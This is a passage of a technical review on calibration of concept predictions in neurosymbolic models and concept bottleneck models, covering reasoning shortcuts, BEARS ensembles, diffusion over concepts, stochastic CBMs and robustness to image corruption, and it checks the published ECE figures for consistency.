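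MNIST-Even-Odd uses all ten digits, but each training pair contains either two even digits or two odd ones, such as 2 + 8 or 1 + 5. Training uses eight such sums, which leave every digit ambiguous. The value the model assigns to 4 determines the values it assigns to the other even digits, and the value it assigns to 1 does the same for the other odd digits. If all values must lie between 0 and 9, each group has six possible assignments, which makes 36 combinations, one of them correct. Marconato and colleagues give the number of shortcuts as 49, which is the total if the value 10 is also allowed. The in-distribution test set has 960 pairs, and the out-of-distribution set has 5,040 pairs covering the other 84 ordered digit combinations.

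In both tasks, the OOD images show the same style of handwriting as the training images. Only the combinations are new.

BDD-OIA has about 16,000 real dashcam frames for training and 4,500 for testing. Rules connect its 21 concepts to the four actions. For example, a green light is a reason to move forward, and an obstacle on the left rules out a left turn. The models receive features from an object detector instead of the raw frames. The detector had already learned from annotated objects, including those in driving scenes, so "without concept labels" is only partly true here. Neither paper reports results on an OOD split of BDD-OIA, so their evidence about shift comes entirely from digit pairs.

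### Calibrated labels and confidently wrong digits

The three systems in BEARS use the rules differently. DeepProbLog computes label probabilities exactly from the concept probabilities. Semantic Loss penalises concepts that break the rules but predicts the label with a small separate network. Logic Tensor Networks uses fuzzy logic. DeepProbLog's results on MNIST-Half are typical:

| | In-distribution | OOD |
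|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 98% | 6% |
| Concept accuracy | 43% | 39% |
| Label ECE | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Concept ECE | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The shortcuts explain all of these accuracies. Under either one, the model reads 0 and 1 correctly and always misreads 2, 3 and 4. Its digit accuracy is therefore 43% on the seven in-distribution pairs, where 0 and 1 make up 6 of the 14 digits, and 39% on the 18 OOD pairs, where they make up 14 of the 36. The in-distribution sums are still right because the errors cancel. For example, a model that reads 2 as 3 and 3 as 2 still gets 5 for 2 + 3. Among the OOD pairs, only 1 + 1 gives the right sum, so sum accuracy is 1 in 18, or 5.6%.

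The model therefore read digits no worse after the shift, but its errors no longer cancelled in the new combinations. It remained confident in its sums, so label ECE rose from almost zero to almost its maximum.

### Concept ECEs that are too high

The concept ECEs in the table are too high for the concept accuracies. If a model is fully confident in every answer, its top-label ECE equals one minus its accuracy, so a concept accuracy of 43% would give an ECE of 0.57 rather than the published 0.69, and 39% would give 0.61 rather than 0.87. A fully confident model would need concept accuracies of about 31% and 13% to produce the published ECEs.

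ECE can exceed one minus accuracy when a model is underconfident in its correct predictions, because gaps in both directions add up, but DeepProbLog was too confident in its sums for this to explain the difference. It treats the two digits as independent, so it can't be more confident in a sum than in its top prediction for either digit. Given the published label accuracies and label ECEs, the concept ECE can therefore be at most about 0.61 in-distribution and 0.75 OOD.

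The way the papers combine the two digits doesn't resolve the problem. Marconato and colleagues stack the predictions for both digits before computing ECE, and van Krieken and colleagues average accuracy over both digits. These choices are compatible and should give ECEs of 0.57 in distribution and 0.61 OOD. Scoring each pair as a single concept doesn't resolve the problem either. Under a shortcut, both digits are right in 3 of the 7 in-distribution pairs and 1 of the 18 OOD pairs, so the ECEs would be 0.57 and 0.94.

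Van Krieken and colleagues found bugs in the metric code of both BEARS and rsbench and recomputed the results from the original runs. For DeepProbLog on MNIST-Half, the concept ECEs were still 69.4% and 86.7%, so either the bugs didn't affect these figures or another error remains.

Marconato and colleagues conclude that concept calibration gets worse OOD while concept accuracy stays about the same. If the accuracies are right, however, concept ECE should rise only from about 0.57 to about 0.61, because 0 and 1 are rarer in the OOD pairs. It is safer to conclude that the concepts were already badly miscalibrated before the shift and stayed that way, while label calibration became much worse. The label figures are consistent with each other, since an accuracy of 6% and an ECE of 0.92 fit an average confidence of about 98%.

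On MNIST-Even-Odd, DeepProbLog's concept accuracy is 0.4% in-distribution but 7.5% OOD. This couldn't happen if the network classified each digit separately, because both test sets contain the same ten digits in fairly similar proportions. BEARS describes one network applied to both digits in its text, but its architecture table lists an encoder that receives the whole two-digit image, which could let a digit's neighbour affect how the model classifies it.

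Comparisons between methods are probably more reliable than the absolute concept ECEs, since the ECEs were calculated the same way for every method. The size of any improvement is less certain.

### How BEARS trains its ensemble

BEARS is designed to make the model uncertain wherever the labels allow more than one interpretation, not to find the correct concepts. On MNIST-Half, such a model would be confident about 0 and 1 and uncertain about 2, 3 and 4.

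It does this by training several concept extractors one after another and averaging their concept probabilities. Extractor number t learns by maximising

log P(correct label) + γ₁ × KL(p_t ‖ average of p_1, …, p_t) + γ₂ × H(p_t)

Here p_t is the new extractor's distribution over concept combinations, and none of the terms uses concept labels. The first term rewards correct label predictions. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p_t is from the average distribution of all extractors so far, including the new one. The third is the entropy of p_t, which rewards an extractor for being uncertain on its own.

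If the first extractor reads the pair (2, 3) as (3, 2) with certainty and the second does the same, the second extractor's KL term is zero. If the second reads the pair as (4, 1) with certainty instead, the average gives each reading a probability of one half, and the KL term is log 2, or about 0.69. Both readings add up to 5, so the second extractor can increase this rewarded term without losing label accuracy. It couldn't do the same for the digit 0, because any other reading would produce wrong sums.

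The average can assign 50% probability to each of (3, 2) and (4, 1) and still predict 5 with certainty, which no single extractor that assumes independence can do.

Marconato and colleagues prove that a large enough ensemble can represent the most uncertain concept distribution that still predicts every label correctly. The proof assumes that each image has only one correct set of concepts and that the rules give only one label for each set. In the worst case, the ensemble needs one member for every reading that fits the labels, which means three for MNIST-Half but an unmanageable number for BDD-OIA. They used 5 extractors for the digit tasks and 20 for BDD-OIA.

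The weights γ₁ and γ₂ need tuning. All extractors learn the same shortcut if the weights are too small, and they differ but predict labels less well if the weights are too large. Training is also slower. In a timing test on MNIST-Half, the fifth extractor took almost seven times as long per batch as plain DeepProbLog.

### Comparison with dropout, Laplace and ordinary ensembles

Marconato and colleagues compared BEARS with four standard ways to represent a network's uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout averages predictions over 30 runs, switching off random neurons in each run at test time. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the trained weights, here those of the concept layer, and averages predictions over weights drawn from it. A probabilistic CBM outputs a normal distribution for each concept instead of a single value. An ordinary deep ensemble trains several networks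 from different starting points, without a term that makes them disagree about the concepts.

The table shows ECEs for DeepProbLog on MNIST-Half, averaged over five runs.

| | Label, in-distribution | Label, OOD | Concept, in-distribution | Concept, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog alone | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| With dropout | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| With Laplace | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
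| As probabilistic CBM | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| With ordinary ensemble | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| With BEARS | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

Dropout and Laplace change little because they vary a single trained model. If that model has learned to read 2 as 3, slightly different weights will usually read it as 3 too. An ordinary ensemble can contain different shortcuts, but only by chance. Its OOD concept ECE has a standard deviation of 0.13 across runs, compared with 0.02 for BEARS, which suggests the ordinary ensemble's members disagreed in some runs and not in others. With Logic Tensor Networks, the ordinary ensemble left OOD concept ECE unchanged at 0.87, while BEARS reduced it to 0.32.

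BEARS lowers the model's confidence out of distribution but doesn't make it more accurate. Label accuracy stays at 6% and concept accuracy at 39%, as with every other method in the table. Given that label accuracy and an ECE of 0.39, the average confidence in a sum is roughly 45%, down from about 98%. The lower confidence could help a user who refuses to act on uncertain predictions.

The concept ECEs for BEARS are at least compatible with its accuracies. If three of the five extractors agree on the same wrong reading of each ambiguous digit, confidence in that reading is 60%. Ambiguous digits make up 57% of the in-distribution digits and 61% of the OOD ones, so the ECE would be 0.34 in-distribution and 0.37 OOD, close to the published 0.37 and 0.38. A user looking at a handwritten 2 might then see 60% for 3 and 40% for 4, which is a useful warning that the reading is unreliable but doesn't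 reveal the right answer.

The lower confidence worsens label calibration in-distribution, where label ECE rises from 0.02 to 0.09. Label accuracy there is 99%, so the model must now be underconfident, with an average confidence of about 90%. On MNIST-Even-Odd, label ECE rises from 0.11 to 0.21, although label accuracy improves from 71% to 93%. Concept ECE falls from 0.81 to 0.25 in-distribution and from 0.85 to 0.25 OOD.

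BEARS also improves label calibration less when label predictions don't depend directly on the concept probabilities. With Semantic Loss, it reduced OOD concept ECE from 0.88 to 0.37, but OOD label ECE only from 0.95 to 0.75, no better than Laplace. Semantic Loss predicts the sum with its own small network, whose predictions can stay confident when the concepts are uncertain.

A plot of the average uncertainty for each possible answer shows that BEARS is uncertain about every digit except 0. This includes 1, even though the training sums also determine how to read a 1, because the plot measures uncertainty about the answer "1" across all images. The second shortcut maps 3 to 1, so a handwritten 3 can raise uncertainty about that answer even if the model always classifies a real 1 correctly.

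### Diffusion over concepts

The extractor in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* represents several interpretations with a single network, because each concept it fills in can depend on the ones it has already filled in.

For a pair labelled 6, the possible readings are (2, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 2). The model can predict 2, 3 or 4 for the first digit, each with probability one third, and then predict the second digit that completes the reading. Each digit prediction is uncertain, but the predicted label is always 6.

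For each training example, the model samples a combination of concepts that fits the label, or comes as close as it can. It then masks (hides) some of them and learns through three loss terms:

- The concept term rewards the model for restoring the masked concepts.
- The label term rewards it for filling in concepts that give the correct label under the rules.
- The entropy term rewards it for spreading probability over different combinations.

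Van Krieken and colleagues tried two versions of the entropy term. The conditional version rewards spreading probability only over combinations that fit the known label, such as the three readings of 6. The unconditional version is easier to compute, but it conflicts with the label term because it rewards spreading probability over all combinations, including those that give the wrong label.

At test time, the model samples 1,000 combinations per image and predicts the label they produce most often. The table lists percentages, with in-distribution first and OOD second. Van Krieken and colleagues averaged ten runs for their own models and reused the five original runs for the others.

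| Task and model | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST-Half** | | | |
| DeepProbLog | 98.2 / 5.8 | 42.8 / 39.0 | 69.4 / 86.7 |
| DeepProbLog with BEARS | 99.2 / 6.3 | 43.3 / 39.5 | 36.8 / 37.9 |
| Diffusion, unconditional | 99.1 / 10.9 | 79.4 / 57.2 | 37.9 / 32.8 |
| Diffusion, conditional | 99.1 / 28.3 | 71.2 / 61.8 | 4.6 / 11.2 |
| **MNIST-Even-Odd** | | | |
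| DeepProbLog | 70.8 / 7.3 | 0.4 / 7.5 | 81.0 / 85.4 |
| DeepProbLog with BEARS | 92.0 / 1.6 | 0.5 / 9.4 | 28.8 / 26.8 |
| Diffusion, unconditional | 97.5 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 4.7 | 20.9 / 19.1 |
| Diffusion, conditional | 98.3 / 0.0 | 20.3 / 14.3 | 2.6 / 11.2 |

The conditional version has by far the lowest concept ECE on both tasks, but a low ECE does not imply high accuracy. On MNIST-Even-Odd, its in-distribution concept ECE is only 2.6%, while its concept accuracy is 20%. Each digit has six readings that fit the training sums. A model that spread its probability evenly over them and picked one at random would be about 17% confident and right about 17% of the time, so it would be well calibrated without being able to tell which reading was correct. The conditional version's accuracy is close to that level.

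BEARS and the unconditional diffusion model have nearly the same in-distribution concept ECE on MNIST-Half, 37% and 38%, but they are miscalibrated in different directions. BEARS gets 43% of digits right, so overconfidence alone could account for its ECE. The unconditional model gets 79% right, so even if it were fully confident in every answer, overconfidence could contribute at most 21 points to its ECE. At least 17 points must therefore come from underconfidence. This assumes that the published accuracy and ECE are comparable, which is doubtful for DeepProbLog. If they are, a correction that lowers confidence would help BEARS and harm the diffusion model.

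The conditional model has the same reported OOD concept ECE, 11.17 ± 1.35, on both digit tasks. Two separate sets of ten runs are very unlikely to agree on both the mean and the standard deviation to two decimal places, so at least one entry is probably a copying error. It is unclear which task the figure belongs to. The in-distribution figures differ between the tasks. Until someone recomputes the OOD figures, the conditional model's ranking on shifted data is plausible but not established for either task.

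Some of its advantage may also come from tuning. Van Krieken and colleagues searched for an entropy weight that balanced calibration against accuracy on the validation set. Measuring concept calibration requires concept labels, so this choice probably used some, even though training didn't. They used the same settings for the unconditional version without tuning it separately, which puts that version at a disadvantage. The model is sensitive to the entropy weight, and someone without concept labels would have to choose it another way.

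The higher concept accuracy on MNIST-Half is hard to explain, because the training sums fit all three readings of the digits equally well. Choosing evenly among the readings would give an in-distribution concept accuracy of 62%, but the diffusion models reached 71% and 79%. Something in the architecture or training seems to favour the correct reading on this task. The effect doesn't reliably extend to other tasks, since the unconditional model's concept accuracy is only 0.4% on MNIST-Even-Odd.

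The rule for turning the 1,000 samples into a label can change OOD accuracy more than the choice of model does. One rule adds the digits in each sample and takes the most common sum. Another takes the most common value for each digit and adds those values. On MNIST-Half, switching from the first rule to the second raised the unconditional model's OOD label accuracy from 11% to 44% but lowered its in-distribution accuracy from 99% to 79%. In-distribution, voting on each digit separately can combine digits from different samples. For example, (3, 2) and (4, 1) both sum to 5, but taking 3 from the first and 1 from the second gives 4. OOD, the links that the model has learned between digits are misleading, so ignoring them helps. A published OOD accuracy for a sampling model therefore needs a description of the voting rule.

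The main comparison gives ECEs only for concepts, so it does not show whether the diffusion model's label probabilities stay calibrated when its label accuracy falls from 99% to 28%, or to almost zero on MNIST-Even-Odd.

### Dashcam results before and after a bug fix

The two papers give very different figures for the same DeepProbLog runs on BDD-OIA. Van Krieken and colleagues attribute the difference to the bugs in the metric code. The table shows F1 scores and mean concept ECEs as printed in BEARS and as van Krieken and colleagues recalculated them.

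| | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Mean concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, original | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| DeepProbLog, recomputed | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| With BEARS, original | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| With BEARS, recomputed | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Diffusion model | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The original mean ECE of 0.84 was suspicious even without evidence from the code. For yes-or-no concepts, a model's confidence in its favoured answer is at least 50%, so a correct answer can contribute an error of at most 0.5 to the average. A mean of 0.84 therefore requires at least 68% of the concept answers to be wrong, well above the 50% expected from guessing. A mean of 0.39 doesn't require such a high error rate.

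After the correction, BEARS still improves on DeepProbLog, lowering concept ECE from 0.39 to 0.16, which is a larger relative improvement than before the correction. But the original paper's ECEs for three groups of concepts probably contain the same error. For DeepProbLog they are 0.75, 0.79 and 0.59, all well above the recomputed mean for the full set. The original comparison with other methods also used the faulty code. In that comparison, Laplace made concept calibration slightly worse and the probabilistic CBM came second to BEARS.

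The diffusion model loses its advantage on these real images. Its concept ECE is slightly higher than BEARS's, its concept F1 is about the same, and its label F1 is one point higher. Both methods recognise the concepts poorly, so their low ECEs mostly reflect appropriate uncertainty.

Part of the improvement from BEARS on BDD-OIA may come from its entropy term rather than from disagreement between its extractors. The entropy term makes each individual extractor less confident, which can lower the ECE of an overconfident model even if all the extractors have learned the same shortcut. Marconato and colleagues set the weight of this term, γ₂, to 1 on BDD-OIA and the KL weight to 0.1, because the KL term alone didn't produce a useful range of shortcuts. On the digit tasks they set γ₂ to zero, so only the KL term encouraged uncertainty.

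### Using uncertainty to choose concept labels

When annotators can label only a few examples, concept uncertainty can help them choose which ones. Marconato and colleagues tested this on a version of Kandinsky, a dataset of drawn images with coloured shapes. Each example has three images, each with three objects that are red, blue or yellow and square, round or triangular. The first two images share a pattern, such as "all shapes are different", and the model predicts whether the third follows it.

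The patterns depend only on which objects match, so the labels can't determine which colour is red or which shape is a square. In one shortcut, the model predicts shape from colour and classifies every red object as a square.

The model couldn't learn the task without concept labels, so the experiment started with labels for ten red squares. Each round added the true shape and colour of ten more objects. Plain DeepProbLog and BEARS each selected the objects whose predicted shape and colour had the highest entropy, and a third version selected objects at random.

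After 50 additional objects, BEARS had a concept accuracy of more than 90%, while plain DeepProbLog and random choice both levelled off at about 75%. Choosing objects by DeepProbLog's own uncertainty was no better than choosing them at random, which makes sense because the model is as confident in its wrong concepts as in its right ones. Label accuracy was high for all three versions throughout, so it did not indicate which had learned the correct concepts.

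This experiment is some of the best evidence for BEARS because it doesn't depend on the doubtful ECE calculation. Choosing objects only requires the model to be more uncertain about the ones it misclassifies, and concept accuracy measures the benefit directly. But the experiment covers only one synthetic task, with objects already cut out of the images.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* later measured how much one labelled image per digit helps on MNIST-Even-Odd. The model reached a digit accuracy of 96% by comparing new images with the labelled ones while searching for digit pairs that fit the sum, whereas a similar search without labelled images reached 27%. The paper evaluates only accuracy and training time, but if the model were fully confident in its predictions, 96% accuracy would give a low concept ECE of 0.04. Ten labelled images may therefore improve concept calibration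 on this task more than an ensemble or a diffusion model trained without any, and they would also make the learned concepts readable as digits.

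## Measured results for models trained with concept labels or vision-language scores

Vandenhirtz et al. and Debole et al. measured concept calibration in CBMs trained with concept labels or vision-language scores, using ordinary test images. Zhang et al. and Espinosa Zarlenga et al. tested such models on shifted images, but mainly measured accuracy, the stability of concept scores and the effect of interventions. None of these four papers reports a concept ECE on shifted data among its main results. BEARS does, but only for models trained without concept labels.

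### Stochastic CBMs

A standard CBM outputs one logit for each concept. A stochastic CBM outputs a normal distribution over all the logits together:

η | x ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x))

Here x is the image and η is the list of concept logits. The vector μ contains the mean logit of each concept. The matrix Σ contains a variance for each concept and a covariance for each pair of concepts. CUB's 112 concepts form 6,216 pairs. The model draws logits from this distribution, converts them to probabilities with the sigmoid, and uses those probabilities to draw the zeros and ones that go to the inference layer. Vandenhirtz and colleagues tried one version that uses the same Σ for every image and another that predicts Σ from the image.

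The covariances determine how a correction spreads. In the warbler example, suppose the mean logits are −0.8 for "primary colour: yellow" and −0.4 for "yellow crown", both variances are 4, and the covariance is 3. A user confirms that the bird is yellow, and the model moves that logit to 3. The mean for the crown moves by the same correction times the covariance divided by the variance:

−0.4 + (3/4) × (3 + 0.8) = 2.45

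A logit of −0.4 corresponds to a probability of 40%, and 2.45 to 92%.

When a user confirms that a concept is present, Koh and colleagues set its logit to the 95th percentile. If the model had already predicted a higher logit, this correction lowers it and shifts related concepts in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead search for the logits that best fit the user's answers within a 99% confidence region around the predicted means, and they only allow movement towards those answers.

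The variances can also affect calibration when nobody intervenes. A logit of exactly 3 gives a probability of 0.95. If the logit instead has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, the average probability over many draws is only about 0.87, because low draws reduce the probability more than high draws raise it. The model can therefore become less confident about a concept without changing its prediction of whether the concept is present.

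The table shows concept accuracy and concept ECE in percent, averaged over ten training runs. The autoregressive CBM predicts each concept from the image and the concepts before it.

| Model | CUB accuracy | CUB ECE | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | Synthetic accuracy | Synthetic ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 95.0 | 2.44 | 85.5 | 4.93 | 61.4 | 22.4 |
| Concept embedding model | 95.1 | 3.25 | 85.1 | 7.11 | 61.4 | 23.6 |
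| Autoregressive CBM | 95.3 | 2.73 | 85.3 | 6.07 | 62.2 | 13.5 |
| Stochastic CBM, one Σ | 95.0 | 2.33 | 85.9 | 2.88 | 61.6 | 20.1 |
| Stochastic CBM, Σ per image | 95.2 | 1.85 | 86.0 | 2.22 | 62.4 | 15.6 |

On CUB, the stochastic CBM with a separate Σ for each image has the lowest ECE. The differences between models are large compared with the variation between training runs (standard deviation below 0.1 points). But all the ECEs are small, and part of each may be noise. If they are means over concepts with 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated model with similar Brier scores could get an ECE of up to about 0.8% by chance. Because the labels are species-level, a low ECE may also partly reflect species recognition.

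CLIP assigns the CIFAR-10 concept labels by comparing each image with a text naming the concept and a text negating it, then choosing the closer text. An ECE of 2.22% therefore means the model's probabilities are well calibrated to CLIP's labels. The concept embedding model has the worst concept accuracy and concept ECE on this dataset but the best label accuracy, 72.2%. Vandenhirtz and colleagues suggest leakage as a possible reason, since the concepts alone don't determine the class.

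The synthetic data are tables of numbers in which the concepts depend on one another in a known way. Every model gets 61–62% of the concepts right, but the hard CBM has an ECE of 22.4% and the autoregressive CBM 13.5%. If all of this error is overconfidence, their average confidence is about 84% and 76%, respectively. Always predicting 0.5 would give a Brier score of 25.0%, where lower is better. The hard CBM (28.8%) and the better stochastic CBM (25.6%) do worse than this, and only the autoregressive CBM (24.8%) does slightly better.

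The autoregressive CBM also models dependence between concepts, but its ECE is higher than the hard CBM's on both image datasets. Concept ECE measures only the calibration of individual concepts, and modelling dependence is evidently not enough to ensure that. A more direct test of the modelled dependence would check predictions for combinations of concepts, such as how often two concepts are both present when the model assigns that combination a probability of 70%.

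The probabilities from stochastic CBMs are at least useful for choosing which concepts to correct. On CUB, label accuracy rose much faster when Vandenhirtz and colleagues corrected the concepts with probabilities closest to 0.5 than when they corrected randomly chosen ones.

### Adding the distribution to a trained CBM

Retraining a CBM takes a lot of compute and is sometimes impossible. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) keeps a trained hard CBM unchanged, uses its logits as the means μ, and trains only a small module that predicts Σ. Training the module on CUB took about 12 minutes, compared with more than two hours for a full stochastic CBM. Label accuracy rose from 67.4% to 68.4%, and concept accuracy stayed at 94.9%.

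The post-hoc model's label accuracy also rose faster under interventions than the original CBM's. After the first few corrections, however, it had lower label accuracy than the fully trained stochastic CBM, and few users would make more corrections than that. A variant trained with random interventions did better but took almost four hours to train.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested accuracy and interventions only on CUB, without a calibration metric or shifted images. A normal distribution is symmetric, so adding variance moves a concept's average probability towards 0.5 but never past it. This fits the unchanged concept accuracy, and it means the module should be able to reduce overconfidence but not correct underconfidence. An evaluator could easily test this by computing concept ECE with the module switched on and off, since the model returns to its original predictions when it is off.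 Hoffmann and colleagues recommend that property for medical models that a regulator has already approved.

### Concept probabilities from 340 annotated images

VH-CBM, the method that Debole and colleagues propose, needs far fewer concept labels. It places each image in the embedding space of CLIP or of DINO, an image model trained without text. A Gaussian process then estimates the concepts from annotated images nearby. Its kernel gives two images z and z′ a similarity of

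α² × exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²)

where α and ρ are fitted constants. Images close together get similar concept scores. Far from any annotated image, the scores return to an average value with a high variance. In each experiment the model had concept labels for 340 images' worth of data, between 0.7% and 7% of the training set.

Debole and colleagues compared VH-CBM with three CBMs that rely on vision-language models. LaBo uses CLIP similarities as concept scores, the label-free CBM learns activations that follow those similarities, and VLG-CBM trains on annotations from an object detector that accepts text queries. They also trained a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings, with as many annotated images as VH-CBM. The datasets are Shapes3D, CUB, CelebA (celebrity faces with concepts such as hair colour) and Derma (skin lesions, with their seven types as concepts).

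The table gives ECCE-R, the calibration metric that doesn't use bins. The last row shows the score a model would get if it gave every concept a probability of 1 in every image, and is not from the paper.

| | Shapes3D | CelebA | Derma | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with all concept labels | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| LaBo | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
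| VLG-CBM | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Linear classifier | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Constant output of 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

LaBo's results are almost identical to the last row, even though its similarities carry some information (concept ROC-AUC of 0.57 to 0.72). The conversion to probabilities probably pushed nearly all of them close to 1. The label-free CBM has the opposite problem on Derma, with probabilities close to 0. Each image shows one of seven lesion types, so a model that gave every type a probability of 0 would score 1/7, or 0.14, which is the published figure. These entries mostly reflect the conversion, and a simple rescaling on the 340 annotated images might improve them greatly.

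The results for the fully supervised CBM are also odd. On Shapes3D, its concept F1 score and ROC-AUC are both 0.99, so it separates present from absent concepts almost perfectly, yet its ECCE-R is 0.38. Only about one concept label in eight is positive, so an error that large must come from overestimating absent concepts. Their average predicted probability must be at least 0.43, whereas a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy would normally give them probabilities near zero. The calibration code may have received scores on a different scale from those used in training.

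The CUB figure of 0.32 also conflicts with the concept ECE of 0.024 that Vandenhirtz and colleagues report for a hard CBM. The choice of metric can't explain the gap, since ECCE-R is normally no larger than ECE. Results from the two papers should not be ranked together until someone explains the gap.

The linear classifier is the fairest comparison for VH-CBM because it learns from the same embeddings and outputs probabilities. VH-CBM is far better calibrated than the linear classifier on CelebA and CUB, somewhat better on Derma, and about equal on Shapes3D. Its probabilities are also informative, with ROC-AUCs between 0.82 and 0.95. With Derma's roughly 2,000 test images, sampling noise alone could give a perfectly calibrated model an expected ECCE-R of up to 0.018, so VH-CBM's 0.02 leaves little room for improvement.

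VH-CBM had one advantage in this comparison, because it selected which concepts to annotate by its own uncertainty while the others used random images. Its calibration was nearly the same with random images, so this advantage doesn't explain it. Compared with using random images, selecting by uncertainty raised concept F1 by one to three points on all four datasets with CLIP. With DINO, it lowered concept F1 by two to four points on three datasets and made no difference on the fourth.

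All of these results come from ordinary test splits. A Gaussian process plausibly has an advantage under shift, since its predictions should become less confident for images far from the annotated ones. But a shifted image can also be close to annotated images that show different concepts, and the model would then make a wrong prediction with high confidence. Testing VH-CBM on corrupted images would show which happens more often.

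### Intervals instead of single probabilities

A concept probability of 0.6 can mean that the model has seen too few similar examples or that the input is ambiguous. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these cases in text. Its model, CREDENCE, has five small networks that share a language model and each predict every concept. The lowest and highest of the five probabilities form an interval called a credal set. The variance between the five measures epistemic uncertainty, which more training data could reduce. A separate output estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the ambiguity of the text, and is trained on cases where human annotators disagreed or could not tell.

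The concept intervals determine a range for the label probability. Suppose the interval for "primary colour: yellow" is 0.2 to 0.4 and the interval for "yellow crown" is 0.3 to 0.6. With the warbler weights from earlier, the lowest possible sum is 4 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 − 2.5 = −1.1, and the highest is 4 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 − 2.5 = 0.3. The label probability is therefore between 25% and 57%. For a concept with a negative weight, the upper end of the interval is used for the lowest sum and the lower end for the highest.

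Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on four text datasets. The most informative is CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews with four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise). CREDENCE's epistemic uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.29 with label errors, compared with 0.19 for an ordinary ensemble of CBMs and 0.14 for evidential learning. In evidential learning, one network predicts a distribution over class probabilities. The networks in CREDENCE disagree more when the prediction is wrong, but only weakly so, and many errors occur where they agree.

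When CREDENCE was trained with disagreement labels, its aleatoric uncertainty had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of annotators who answered "unknown", compared with 0.36 for the ensemble. CREDENCE also got 0.36 without any training for ambiguity. A version trained to predict the size of its concept errors, which requires no disagreement labels, reached 0.52, so the disagreement labels account for much, but not all, of the improvement.

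Neither correlation measures calibration, because both would stay the same if every interval were half as wide. To test the intervals, an evaluator could collect the reviews with an interval near 0.6 to 0.8 for "good service" and check whether the concept is present in 60% to 80% of them. The method doesn't guarantee this, because all five networks learn from the same examples and can make the same mistake. The paper reports an ECE for CEBaB that falls from 0.078 with no training for ambiguity to 0.041 with training on disagreement, but the table doesn't show whether it is for concepts or labels.

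The paper recommends correcting the most ambiguous concepts first. On CEBaB, replacing the five concepts with the highest aleatoric uncertainty raised label accuracy by 18.7 points, versus 6.4 for the five with the highest epistemic uncertainty. But CEBaB has only four concepts, so replacing five would replace all of them under either rule, and the two gains should be equal. The recommendation needs a clearer test before anyone relies on it.

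### Three CBMs under ten corruptions

Zhang and colleagues ran three trained CBMs on clean and corrupted versions of the same images. Four of the corruptions come from a standard benchmark: motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and fog. The other six simulate faults such as dead pixels, dust on the lens or missing scan lines. All three models start from the same CLIP image encoder, and none adapts to the corrupted images.

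The models use different kinds of concepts. DCBM uses groups of similar image regions from the training set, so its concepts are visual examples rather than words. The label-free CBM uses concept names, as does the post-hoc CBM on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On CUB, the post-hoc CBM uses directions learned from the 112 labelled attributes. The table shows averages over the ten corruptions at the highest of five severities.

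| | DCBM | Label-free CBM | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, clean to corrupted | 70% to 27% | 75% to 35% | 72% to 32% |
| ImageNet images whose top concept changes | 91% | 83% | 82% |
| CUB accuracy, clean to corrupted | 76% to 16% | 75% to 23% | 78% to 29% |
| CUB images whose top concept changes | 100% | 94% | 89% |

Gaussian noise reduced accuracy the most, to between 5% and 9% on ImageNet. The explanations also changed beyond the top concept. On average, fewer than two of an ImageNet image's top five concepts stayed in the top five.

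The CLIP embeddings of the images changed less. Their cosine similarity to the clean embeddings averaged 0.72 on ImageNet and stayed at or above 0.59 for every corruption. Zhang and colleagues conclude that corruption largely preserves the direction of the embedding and mainly reorders the concepts. "Largely" is debatable, because a cosine of 0.59 is an angle of 54 degrees, and hard to judge without knowing how similar the embeddings of unrelated images are.

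Their comparison with a linear classifier that has no concept layer is stronger evidence. They trained it directly on the CLIP embeddings of CUB images. At medium severity it classified 59% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 51% for the post-hoc CBM, 40% for the label-free CBM and 35% for DCBM. Its lead was much smaller on clean images, where it scored 81% and the concept models scored 75–78%. The corrupted embeddings therefore still contained species information that the concept models failed to use.

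Measuring the entropy of DCBM's concept scores doesn't help detect corrupted inputs. On ImageNet, DCBM applies a softmax to nearly equal scores for 2,048 concepts, so each concept gets about 1/2,048, or 0.0005. The entropy is therefore close to its maximum on clean images and can barely increase on corrupted ones. Even at the highest corruption severity, it changed by less than 0.001.

The inference layer, however, reacts strongly to differences that barely change the entropy. Before this layer, DCBM standardises each score by dividing it by its typical variation, which is about 0.00001 to 0.00003. In one photograph of a cockatoo, dead pixels reduced the top concept's score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The standardised score fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model changed its prediction to an egret. Zhang and colleagues suggest monitoring the order of the concepts instead. In deployment, the clean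 version of the same image is usually not available, so this would require a different reference.

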